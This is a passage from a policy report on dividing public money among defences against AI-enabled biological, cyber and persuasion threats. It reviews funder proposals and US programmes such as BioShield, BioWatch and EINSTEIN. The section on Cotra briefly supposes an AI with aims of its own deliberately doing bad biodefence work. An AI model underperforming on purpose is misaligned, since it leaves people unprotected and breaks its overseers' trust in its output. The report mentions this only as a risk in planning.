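Martin and Pindyck apply the method to seven real dangers, using numbers they call speculative. They put the cost of averting bioterrorism at 3 percent of consumption. If people are moderately averse to risk, they would pay 4.7 percent to avert it, and society should avert both bioterrorism and a "mega-virus", meaning a natural epidemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza. If people are much more averse to risk, they would pay 7.9 percent to avert bioterrorism, but society should still avert the mega-virus and not bioterrorism, because other catastrophes become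 more urgent.

At $50 billion a year this effect matters little by itself, although Martin and Pindyck warn that many small projects can add up to a large one. Their approach to related dangers is more useful here. They count a policy that protects against two catastrophes as a single project with the benefits of both. By the same reasoning, the value of a respirator stockpile should include protection against natural epidemics as well as attacks.

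The three threats can also make each other worse. Ransomware that closes hospitals during an epidemic raises the death toll, and a rumour campaign can keep people away from a vaccine. Spending on election offices and local reporters might therefore also reduce deaths from disease, and a planner who counted only political harm would then give information defence too little.

### Spending in stages

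Planners face deep uncertainty when they can't agree on the probabilities, or even on which outcomes are possible. Such uncertainty is a good reason to spend part of the money first, learn from the results and then decide how to spend the rest.

Suppose a government has $10 billion, and a proven defence avoids $1.20 of loss per dollar. A new defence has an even chance of avoiding either $3 of loss per dollar or none. Spending everything on the new defence avoids $15 billion on average, compared with $12 billion for the proven one. If the government instead spends $1 billion on a trial of the new defence and puts the other $9 billion into whichever turns out better, it avoids $20.4 billion on average. This assumes that the trial gives a clear answer and that no disaster happens while it runs.

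The foreword to The Launch Sequence, the Institute for Progress collection that includes the Great Refactor, recommends a similar approach. It describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first sign of a dangerous AI ability and its wide availability. Signs that an unreleased model could help make biological weapons might trigger a build-up of protective equipment and wastewater monitoring.

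This works only if the buffer is longer than the time needed to build the defence. Haigh of Britain's NCSC puts the gap between restricted and open models at four to six months for cyber abilities. If the gap in biology is similar, a government could buy access to software or hire investigators in time, but it couldn't count on getting 50 million respirators from factories that had no steady orders. It makes more sense to buy defences that take long to build before the warning, and to keep money in reserve for those that can be bought quickly.

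### What real proposals put first

The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is the largest private commitment in this area. Zaremba, who leads the foundation's resilience work, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the money covers both AI resilience and research on curing diseases, but he gives neither a split nor an end date. The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants when he described his plans. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, expected the foundation to spend at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes, which also include jobs and community grants.

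Taylor's update listed children and young people, biosecurity and the safety of AI models as the first areas for resilience work. Zaremba later added cyber defence, but neither listed political persuasion. In biology, Zaremba would prioritise pathogen-agnostic defences, because AI could help people create many different agents. In cyber, he expects to concentrate on important organisations with few resources, since large companies can pay for their own protection. Both choices fit the equal-return rule, which favours defences that nobody else is buying. A government should take the fund into account when planning, but would be unwise to cut its own budget because of a pledge that the foundation could spend mostly on medicine.

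The Launch Sequence has a different balance. Its foreword refers to 16 projects, chosen partly because companies are unlikely to do them unprompted and because they could be completed or set up by 2030. Four are mainly about cyber security or proving that critical software works correctly, one is about detecting pathogens, and none is about persuasion. Most of the rest aim to speed up science. This suggests that the editors found more good engineering projects in cyber than in biology or persuasion, though the number of projects doesn't show how money should be divided.

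The institute's reasoning also explains why the biological threat may need less money even though it favours attackers most. The institute argues that defenders can quickly deploy the same AI abilities that automate cyber attacks, so faster defence may be enough. In parts of biology, it expects new defences to spread too slowly to stop the worst pandemics, so it also wants to restrict access, mainly through synthesis screening, which costs the government little.

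*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes speeding up particular uses of AI that help society avoid disaster. Some of these uses, such as monitoring for pandemic pathogens and strengthening information security, address specific dangers. Others would help people forecast events, check facts or negotiate agreements. The paper suggests that about 30 percent of the people who work on existential risk should focus on this, but it doesn't propose how to divide money.

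Forethought argues that getting a protective ability even a few months sooner can matter if it then arrives before the dangerous one. If a tool would prevent $10 billion of losses a year, getting it six months sooner is worth $5 billion. But public money can speed up a tool only if the market would otherwise be slow to build it. Forethought expects gains of perhaps weeks or months for tools with obvious commercial value, and possibly years for those with little. This makes pathogen monitoring a better use of public money than fraud detection for banks. Forethought's fact-checking tools could also support information defence, though if a government ran them, people would object to it acting as an official judge of truth.

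Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), would change the division over time. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that once AI can automate most AI research, society might have a year or less before the systems become too powerful to control. At that point she would redirect as much AI labour as possible from building better AI to protective work, including software repair, biodefence, research on keeping AI under control, and better collective decisions. Funders could prepare by holding billions of dollars to buy computing time and owning chips or shares in chipmakers in case prices rise.

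AI learns best on tasks where success can be checked quickly, such as coding, and Cotra expects it to be much less help in running a factory. She therefore suggests starting now on stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines. A public budget should likewise fund physical defences early and keep part of the cyber money for later, when each dollar may pay for far more code repair. Some cyber defence, such as replacing a utility's old pumps, is physical work that AI labour would not do, so it should start early too.

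Cotra thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that AI companies, under pressure from competitors, don't redirect enough of their AI labour. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 skilled people might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety. The AI might also be good at little besides AI research, or deliberately do bad work on biodefence if it had aims of its own. A government that relied only on this plan would have no defences if the period of useful AI help were too short, which is another reason to buy some now.

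| Proposal | Biology | Cyber | Persuasion | Split of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Pathogen-agnostic defence | Help for organisations with few resources | Not listed | None published |
| The Launch Sequence | One project on detection, plus screening rules | Four projects | None | None |
| Forethought | Screening and monitoring for pathogens | Information security, especially for AI models | Fact-checking and forecasting tools | None |
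| Cotra | Stockpiles now, AI research later | Software repair by AI | AI help with collective decisions | None |

A finance ministry could not work out from these proposals how to divide $50 billion. Cotra and the three funders or organisations with a list of projects all include biology and cyber, but they give persuasion little or no place. American spending already has a similar pattern.

### The case for each split

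The next table compares four ways to spend $50 billion in the worked example. It shows the total remaining loss, in billions of dollars a year, if the biological loss without defence is 10, 100 or 1,000.

| Split (biology / cyber / persuasion) | Biological loss of 10 | Biological loss of 100 | Biological loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly biology (40 / 8 / 2) | 40 | 52 | 174 |
| Mostly cyber (10 / 37 / 3) | 13 | 68 | 614 |
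| Even between biology and cyber (23.5 / 23.5 / 3) | 18 | 46 | 324 |
| Equal thirds | 24 | 63 | 454 |

The argument for a mostly biological budget is that the worst case is so much worse than the others. If the three estimates of biological losses are equally likely, their average is 370, and the best split gives biology 40.9. A planner who is unsure which estimate is right should not simply use the middle one, because the high one contributes far more to the average. The same defences would also reduce losses from natural epidemics, which strengthens the argument. Few private buyers would pay for these defences, many of which take years to build.

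But this reasoning gives great weight to the highest estimate, and a high estimate of the loss doesn't prove that spending will reduce it. If k for biology were 200, spending 40 on biology would remove only 18 percent of the biological loss. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also found no clear sign that AI helped novices complete the core tasks, although it tested models from 2025.

A mostly cyber budget is best if the large biological losses are very unlikely or hard to prevent. The evidence that AI has changed the threat is strongest in cyber, where the newest models have taken over simulated company networks, though no security team was defending them. Attacks also happen every week, so a government can find out within months whether its spending shortens the patch gap. Mistakes are therefore easier to correct than in biology, where a decade without a disaster is weak evidence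 that the spending worked. Defenders also have a reason to act quickly, because old flaws will become more dangerous as capable models spread.

The main objection is that many victims, such as banks, already pay for their own protection. The figure for cyber losses should therefore include only the losses that owners would not prevent themselves, along with the harm to other people. This could make L for cyber much smaller than the headline losses. A mostly cyber budget also does by far the worst in the table if the biological loss turns out to be large.

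An even split between biology and cyber is attractive when planners distrust all the estimates. Under the middle estimate of biological losses, it leaves total losses of $45.6 billion a year, compared with $43.7 billion under the best possible split. Small errors in the division therefore add little to losses. An even split also keeps skilled people and suppliers working on both threats, so the government can move money later without starting from nothing.

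An equal three-way split would be much harder to justify. After the first $2.9 billion, another $13.8 billion for persuasion would avoid only about $2.4 billion of loss. This depends on the assumed loss of $10 billion, and the harm to a democracy could be far larger. But even a tenfold increase in that loss would raise the best amount to spend on persuasion only to about $7 billion. The example also assumes that persuasion defence is cheap and effective up to that point, whereas the evidence for real measures is weak and they could threaten free speech. It would make sense to fund the few measures that look useful and wait for better evidence before spending more.

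## Can governments spend this much well, and could it backfire?

A government is likely to spend tens of billions of dollars a year well only if it expands programmes at a pace they can absorb, tests whether they work and closes the ones that don't. American programmes since 2001 include one clear success, one clear failure and two with mixed results.

### Three biological programmes

| Programme | Public money | Aim | Result | Main reasons |
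|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project BioShield | $5.6bn for 2004–2013, yearly sums since | Buy medical countermeasures that have no commercial market | 14 products in the national stockpile | Guaranteed money, but slow purchases tied to a fixed list of threats |
| BioWatch | About $80m a year, over $1.5bn by 2025 | Detect an airborne attack early | Frequent false alarms, no proven ability to detect an attack | Installed before proper testing, with no performance requirements |
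| Operation Warp Speed | Roughly $18bn by the end of 2020 | Produce Covid-19 vaccines fast | Two authorised vaccines within seven months | Several bets at once, advance purchases |

Congress created BioShield in 2004 because companies had little reason to develop an anthrax or smallpox drug that only a government would buy. Congress set aside ten years of funding at once, so companies knew they would have a customer. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) credits this guarantee with helping to add 14 products to the stockpile, at an average of no more than $400 million each.

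BioShield's first contract failed. The health department agreed to pay VaxGen $877 million for a new anthrax vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *GAO critiques anthrax vaccine procurement, management*. It cancelled the deal in December 2006 after VaxGen missed a milestone. Under BioShield's original rules, a company got most of its money only on delivery, which protected taxpayers but left a small company like VaxGen to finance years of development alone. That same month, Congress created BARDA, which can pay companies during development.

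VaxGen was an exception. By 2009 the department had signed nine BioShield contracts and terminated only one, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The lasting problem is that the law limits BioShield to buying products against agents that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has formally declared a "material threat", and DHS has been slow to add new ones. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* proposes that Congress remove this limit and that health officials regularly look for useful defences other than drugs, such as air filters and better respirators. Two employees of Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that promotes such technologies, wrote it, but the proposal makes sense if attackers can choose agents that aren't on the list. Congress could start by exempting a quarter of the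 money from the limit and comparing the results.

BioWatch, a network of air samplers in American cities, began in 2003. Workers collect a filter from each sampler once a day, and a laboratory tests it for five or six known agents. The result can arrive as late as 36 hours after a release. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Saving Sisyphus* (2021) considers it far more likely that sick people arriving at hospitals would reveal an attack first.

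DHS officials claimed that BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. But GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that they had never worked out how sensitive the system must be to do this, so they couldn't tell whether its test results were good enough. They also can't test it by releasing live anthrax in a city. Between 2003 and 2014 the system produced 149 false positives, about one a month, according to WFDD's *US bioterrorism detection program unreliable, report finds*. The National Academies partly blame the rushed rollout in 2003, which left too little time for testing.

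Attempts to replace BioWatch repeated the mistake. DHS approved a faster version without enough evidence that it would work, and cancelled it in 2014. Its expected lifetime cost was $5.7 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Life-Cycle Cost Of Next-Generation DHS Bio-Detection Program Pegged At $5.7 Billion*. DHS began testing devices for the next replacement in 2018, before asking local officials what they needed. The commission expected that design to allow one false alarm per location per day. With just one location in each of the 35 areas BioWatch then covered, that would be almost 13,000 false alarms a year.

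BioWatch still operated in 32 metropolitan areas in 2025. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* describes it as the only civilian US system that can give early warning of a biological attack. Congress has been unwilling to close it before a replacement is ready, and no politician would want to have shut it down shortly before an attack. But the money could do more elsewhere, because $80 million a year would pay for 40 sequencing sites at the $2 million per site assumed earlier.

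DHS now wants to try again on a larger scale, according to *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026). The department is testing about 16 detection technologies in New York's subway, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Augurs Major Biosurveillance Investments*. This is a better start than in 2003, provided that, before buying anything, DHS publishes the smallest attack the system must detect, how fast it must do so, and how many false alarms local officials will accept.

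Operation Warp Speed had a much clearer target. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) notes that it backed six vaccines that work in different ways, so a single scientific problem was less likely to stop them all. It also paid for doses before anyone knew which vaccines would succeed. Inside Government Contracts' *New GAO Report HHS Faces Outstanding Issues as It Assumes Vaccine Responsibilities* (2022) reports that this made production and distribution faster. One vaccine fell far behind after a weak result in older people, and another never received American authorisation, but the others still supplied enough doses for every eligible person in the country.

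If each vaccine independently has a 30 percent chance of success, two vaccines give a 51 percent chance of at least one success, and six give 88 percent. The four extra vaccines are expensive, but the whole programme cost about 0.1 percent of the estimated $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States.

Warp Speed is still a poor guide to what money can do in normal times. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years, and Covid-19 was so common that large trials produced results within months. A vaccine against a disease that nobody has can't go through such a trial. Regulators may accept evidence from animals instead, but that leaves more uncertainty about how well the vaccine will work in people.

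### A cyber programme with the wrong measurements

DHS's National Cybersecurity Protection System, known as EINSTEIN, is meant to detect and block attacks on federal networks, analyse them and help agencies share information. It had cost more than $1.2 billion by fiscal 2014, and SecurityWeek reported that the total was expected to reach $5.7 billion by 2018.

GAO's *Information Security* (2016) found that EINSTEIN only partly met its aims. The system checked traffic for known patterns of malicious activity but not for departures from a network's normal behaviour, so a new kind of attack could pass unnoticed. According to Federal Times' *GAO* (2016), EINSTEIN could block attacks in only some types of traffic, and DHS's measurements did not show how much value it provided. DHS agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations. But in 2020 Russian spies got into several federal agencies through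 a SolarWinds software update, and EINSTEIN did not catch them. The private security company FireEye discovered the campaign after the spies broke into its own network.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, was more positive in June 2026, calling EINSTEIN and related programmes a "great success" on which the agency should build (Federal News Network, *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD*, 2026). Both views could be right, since a system that stops thousands of routine attacks may be useful and still miss the most serious one. An auditor would need to know what losses EINSTEIN prevented to decide whether it was worth its price, and DHS wasn't measuring that.

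Cost and schedule estimates for such programmes are also unreliable. GAO (2026) found that 15 of 19 major DHS programmes with approved goals for cost, schedule and performance had revised those goals, some more than once. A change in the threat can justify a revision, but a budget office should expect most first estimates to change.

### What limits rapid growth

Skilled staff are the most immediate limit, and CISA shows that a government can lose them much faster than it can replace them. The agency had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 at the latest count in MeriTalk's *Mullin*. A November 2025 memo put vacancies in key areas at about 40 percent, according to IT Brew's *CISA to prioritize new hires in 2026* (2025). ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* reports that the budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut about $700 million and another 900 jobs.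 Yet in June 2026 the homeland security secretary told Congress he wanted to recruit about 600 people, which would take a year or longer.

By September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance (International Business Times UK, *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*). In late November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected over 400 more and was exempt from the usual hiring limits (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). Even these hires would not replace the nearly 1,000 staff lost. Some of the damage may also remain after the vacancies are filled, because organisations that used to ask CISA for help have turned to consultants and industry groups (CyberScoop, *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*). Nobody has measured how the cuts affected security,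 but in August lawmakers asked GAO to investigate (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

The cyber purchases proposed earlier would cost about $3.5 billion a year. If one official can properly oversee $10 million of contracts, the government would need 350 officials to oversee these purchases, more than CISA is known to have added this year.

Factory capacity is another limit on how much governments can spend well. In 2021 workers at a Baltimore plant making two Covid-19 vaccines mixed up their ingredients and ruined up to 15 million doses of one vaccine. The plant's owner, Emergent BioSolutions, was an experienced government supplier, but it had expanded production very quickly, and more money would not have trained its staff any sooner. A government that wants factories ready for an emergency has to place regular orders beforehand.

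Approval rules also cause delays, often for good reason. BioShield can buy products up to ten years from approval, so the stockpile can hold drugs that doctors may use only under an emergency authorisation. Dropping safety trials would save time but could leave the public unwilling to take the product. A government can save time more safely by hiring more reviewers and agreeing in advance what evidence it will accept.

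The health agencies' plan to raise BARDA's budget from $1.8 billion to $13.7 billion in one year would run into all of these limits. If the budget grew by 50 percent a year, it would reach the same level in five years. The slower growth would give BARDA time to train contract managers, and Congress could stop it if early purchases went badly.

### One owner and steadier money

Congress sets most budgets one year at a time, which is a poor fit for vaccine development and for companies deciding whether to build a factory. When lawmakers miss the deadline, agencies usually have to keep spending at or near last year's level. A 76-day shutdown of DHS in 2026 contributed to departures from CISA, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*.

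Nobody is in charge of the whole biodefence budget either. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense counted 15 departments, eight independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution with some role in it. Each negotiates its own budget, and separate subcommittees in Congress then consider the requests. DHS runs BioWatch and the health department supports hospitals, so an official who thinks BioWatch's money should go to hospitals has no simple way to move it.

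In its 2018 report the commission proposed several changes:

- The vice president would lead biodefence, with a White House deputy and a senior budget official in charge of the details.
- The budget office would send Congress a single biodefence request that shows what each programme has achieved and how it serves the national strategy.
- That request would include a five-year spending plan, and long projects would get money for several years at once, as BioShield did in its first decade.
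- Members of Congress from both parties and both chambers would work out how their committees could review the subject together.
- An emergency fund of at least $2 billion, with no expiry date, would pay for the first response to an outbreak.

The existing public health emergency fund had about $57,000 left when the commission wrote this. When Zika arrived in 2016, Congress took seven months to approve emergency money, and money taken from existing biodefence programmes paid for part of the response. A small reserve that Congress created for CDC shortly afterwards worked better. In early 2020 it let health officials start spending up to $105 million on Covid-19 weeks before Congress passed its first emergency bill.

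The commission expected the full budget process to take about three years to mature. The government has adopted part of it, as the budget office's 2023 count of biodefence spending resembles the first step. But listing programmes together doesn't give anyone the power to move money between them. The commission points to the intelligence agencies, whose director has real influence over a shared budget. Their example shows the arrangement is possible, but there is little evidence that it improves results.

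Steady funding can also keep a weak programme going, as it did with BioWatch, which received about $80 million a year for well over a decade. Long-term programmes should therefore have to pass a test to receive the later years' money. A vaccine project might be promised five years of funding but lose the last three if it fails an early trial.

### Ways of paying

The form of payment decides who loses money when a project fails.

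| Way of paying | Who bears most of the risk | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Government | Research, repair of open-source code | Money can continue without results |
| Guaranteed purchases | Seller | Respirators, vaccines with a clear specification | Small companies may run out of cash |
| Prizes | Competitors | Software that judges can test quickly | Nobody may pay to put the winner into use |
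| Regulation that makes firms pay | Firms and their customers | Synthesis screening, security updates from manufacturers | Small firms may struggle to comply |
| Public services | Government | Small hospitals and water utilities | A budget cut can end the service quickly |

Suppose developing a drug costs $500 million and has a 25 percent chance of success. A company would need a guaranteed profit of $2 billion on a successful drug to break even on average. If the government also gives a $300 million grant, a guarantee of $800 million is enough. The government's expected cost is $500 million either way, but if it gives the grant, it loses $300 million when the drug fails. Without the grant, the company has to raise the full $500 million, which a large drug company can do but a company like VaxGen probably can't.

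Warp Speed used both methods. Moderna received public money for development as well as orders for doses. Pfizer paid for its own development and took a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable once it had an authorised vaccine to deliver. A government should offer both options when it doesn't know which companies need money for development.

Prizes are cheap when entrants need little more than time and computers. In September 2026 DHS offered up to $999,990 for algorithms that find signs of a threat in genetic data from the environment. No one would run a vaccine trial for that sum. DARPA's cyber contest also showed that a prize can produce software that writes patches but can't get hospitals to install them.

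Regulation costs the treasury least, but it shifts the cost to others. A duty to screen DNA orders adds a little to the price of each order, which is reasonable because the buyers and sellers create the risk. Requiring a poor rural hospital to replace its equipment may take money from nursing, so public services or grants are fairer there and more likely to work.

### Research that also teaches attack

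Scientists sometimes make or study dangerous agents to prepare for them, and an accident, theft or published result could then cause the harm they were trying to prevent. American laboratories for dangerous agents multiplied after the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI blamed on a biodefence scientist. In 2009 GAO found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking how many there were. In 2015 the Pentagon admitted that an army laboratory in Utah had mistakenly sent live anthrax to dozens of other laboratories over about a decade. Those laboratories thought the samples were dead, and no one is known to have fallen ill.

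The main safeguard is to review risky experiments before the government funds them. In 2017 the United States set up such a review for the riskiest work, but only a handful of projects went through it in the first five years, too few to show whether reviews prevent accidents. Critics suspected that scientists and funders were leaving out projects that should have been reviewed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research until stricter rules were ready. A pause prevents accidents in the work it covers, but it can also delay useful studies and doesn't bind laboratories that use private or foreign money.

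Choosing safer defences is more reliable. Developing respirators, air filters and ultraviolet lamps does not require research that makes pathogens more dangerous. A budget that favours them funds few new laboratories and little training in skills an attacker could use.

### Software flaws that governments keep secret

Intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret so they can use them against foreign targets. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted English hospitals in 2017, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software using a tool stolen from the NSA, which had developed it. The NSA had reportedly known about the flaw for more than five years before Microsoft fixed it.

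American agencies now have to bring newly discovered security flaws to a joint review, which weighs each flaw's value for spying against its danger to the public. The government has reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret. Without that second number, outsiders can't judge whether the review favours defence.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that other people independently discover about 5.7 percent of secret software flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw kept secret for five years has a 25 percent chance of being found by someone else. AI tools could make these rediscoveries much more common, since different teams already report many of the same flaws to maintainers. If the rate rose to 30 percent a year, the five-year chance would be 83 percent. So the case for disclosing flaws quickly gets stronger as AI improves.

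A public programme that pays people to find flaws should have a rule that every flaw goes to the maintainer for repair. This matters especially for the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, because the NSA is one of its partners. Companies will stop sending reports if they suspect that the NSA will keep them for its own use.

### Rivals who see preparation for attack

The theory that defences can unsettle a rival has examples in biology. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Former insiders said many of its officials assumed the Americans were cheating too. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The American government regarded this as defensive research, but some arms control experts thought it violated the treaty.

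Countries in the treaty agreed to report annually from 1987 on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, and in 1991 they added their biodefence programmes. Only a little over half send a report in a typical year, and no inspectors check the contents. The Soviet Union took part in the first rounds while hiding its weapons programme. France and Germany have gone further by inviting foreign experts into biodefence laboratories, but there is no good evidence on whether such visits make rivals less suspicious.

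Secrecy should therefore be an exception that an agency has to justify. A country can publish how many masks and hospital beds it has without helping an attacker much. Research on how an enemy might deliver a weapon is far more likely to alarm other states, and a government should fund such research only when it can't learn the same thing from cheaper, more visible defensive work.

### Money taken from ordinary public health

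Preparing for a rare attack can take staff away from dealing with everyday disease. In 2003 the United States, fearing a smallpox attack, tried to vaccinate up to 500,000 health workers. Only about 40,000 volunteered, and local health departments put off other work to run the clinics. BioWatch's false alarms have also taken up local health officials' time.

Moving money from general clinics to specialised defence can also leave a country less prepared for an attack, because the clinics' nurses and laboratories would have to respond to it. Suppose a government takes $1 billion from general clinics, where it would prevent $3 billion in losses, and spends it on a specialised defence that prevents $2 billion. The country is $1 billion worse off, even though the new programme looks like a success when judged alone.

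A common safeguard is to require that new federal money add to existing health spending rather than replace it. Auditors can enforce this only if they know what a state would have spent otherwise, which is hard to prove after a few years. A dedicated fund is easier to monitor, but Congress can still take money out of it. In 2010 Congress created a fund for prevention and public health, and two years later it cut $6.25 billion from the fund's future budgets, mainly to help pay doctors' fees.

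Defences that people use every day are better protected against such raids. Hospitals and parents would notice if a government disbanded trial teams or switched off classroom filters, but few people would notice if it let a stockpile expire. GAO found that anthrax vaccine worth about $100 million a year was at risk of going to waste in BioShield's early years. Governments can reduce this waste by supplying stock to hospitals or the armed forces before it expires and then replacing it. This works for masks and common medicines, but there is too little demand for most drugs against rare agents.
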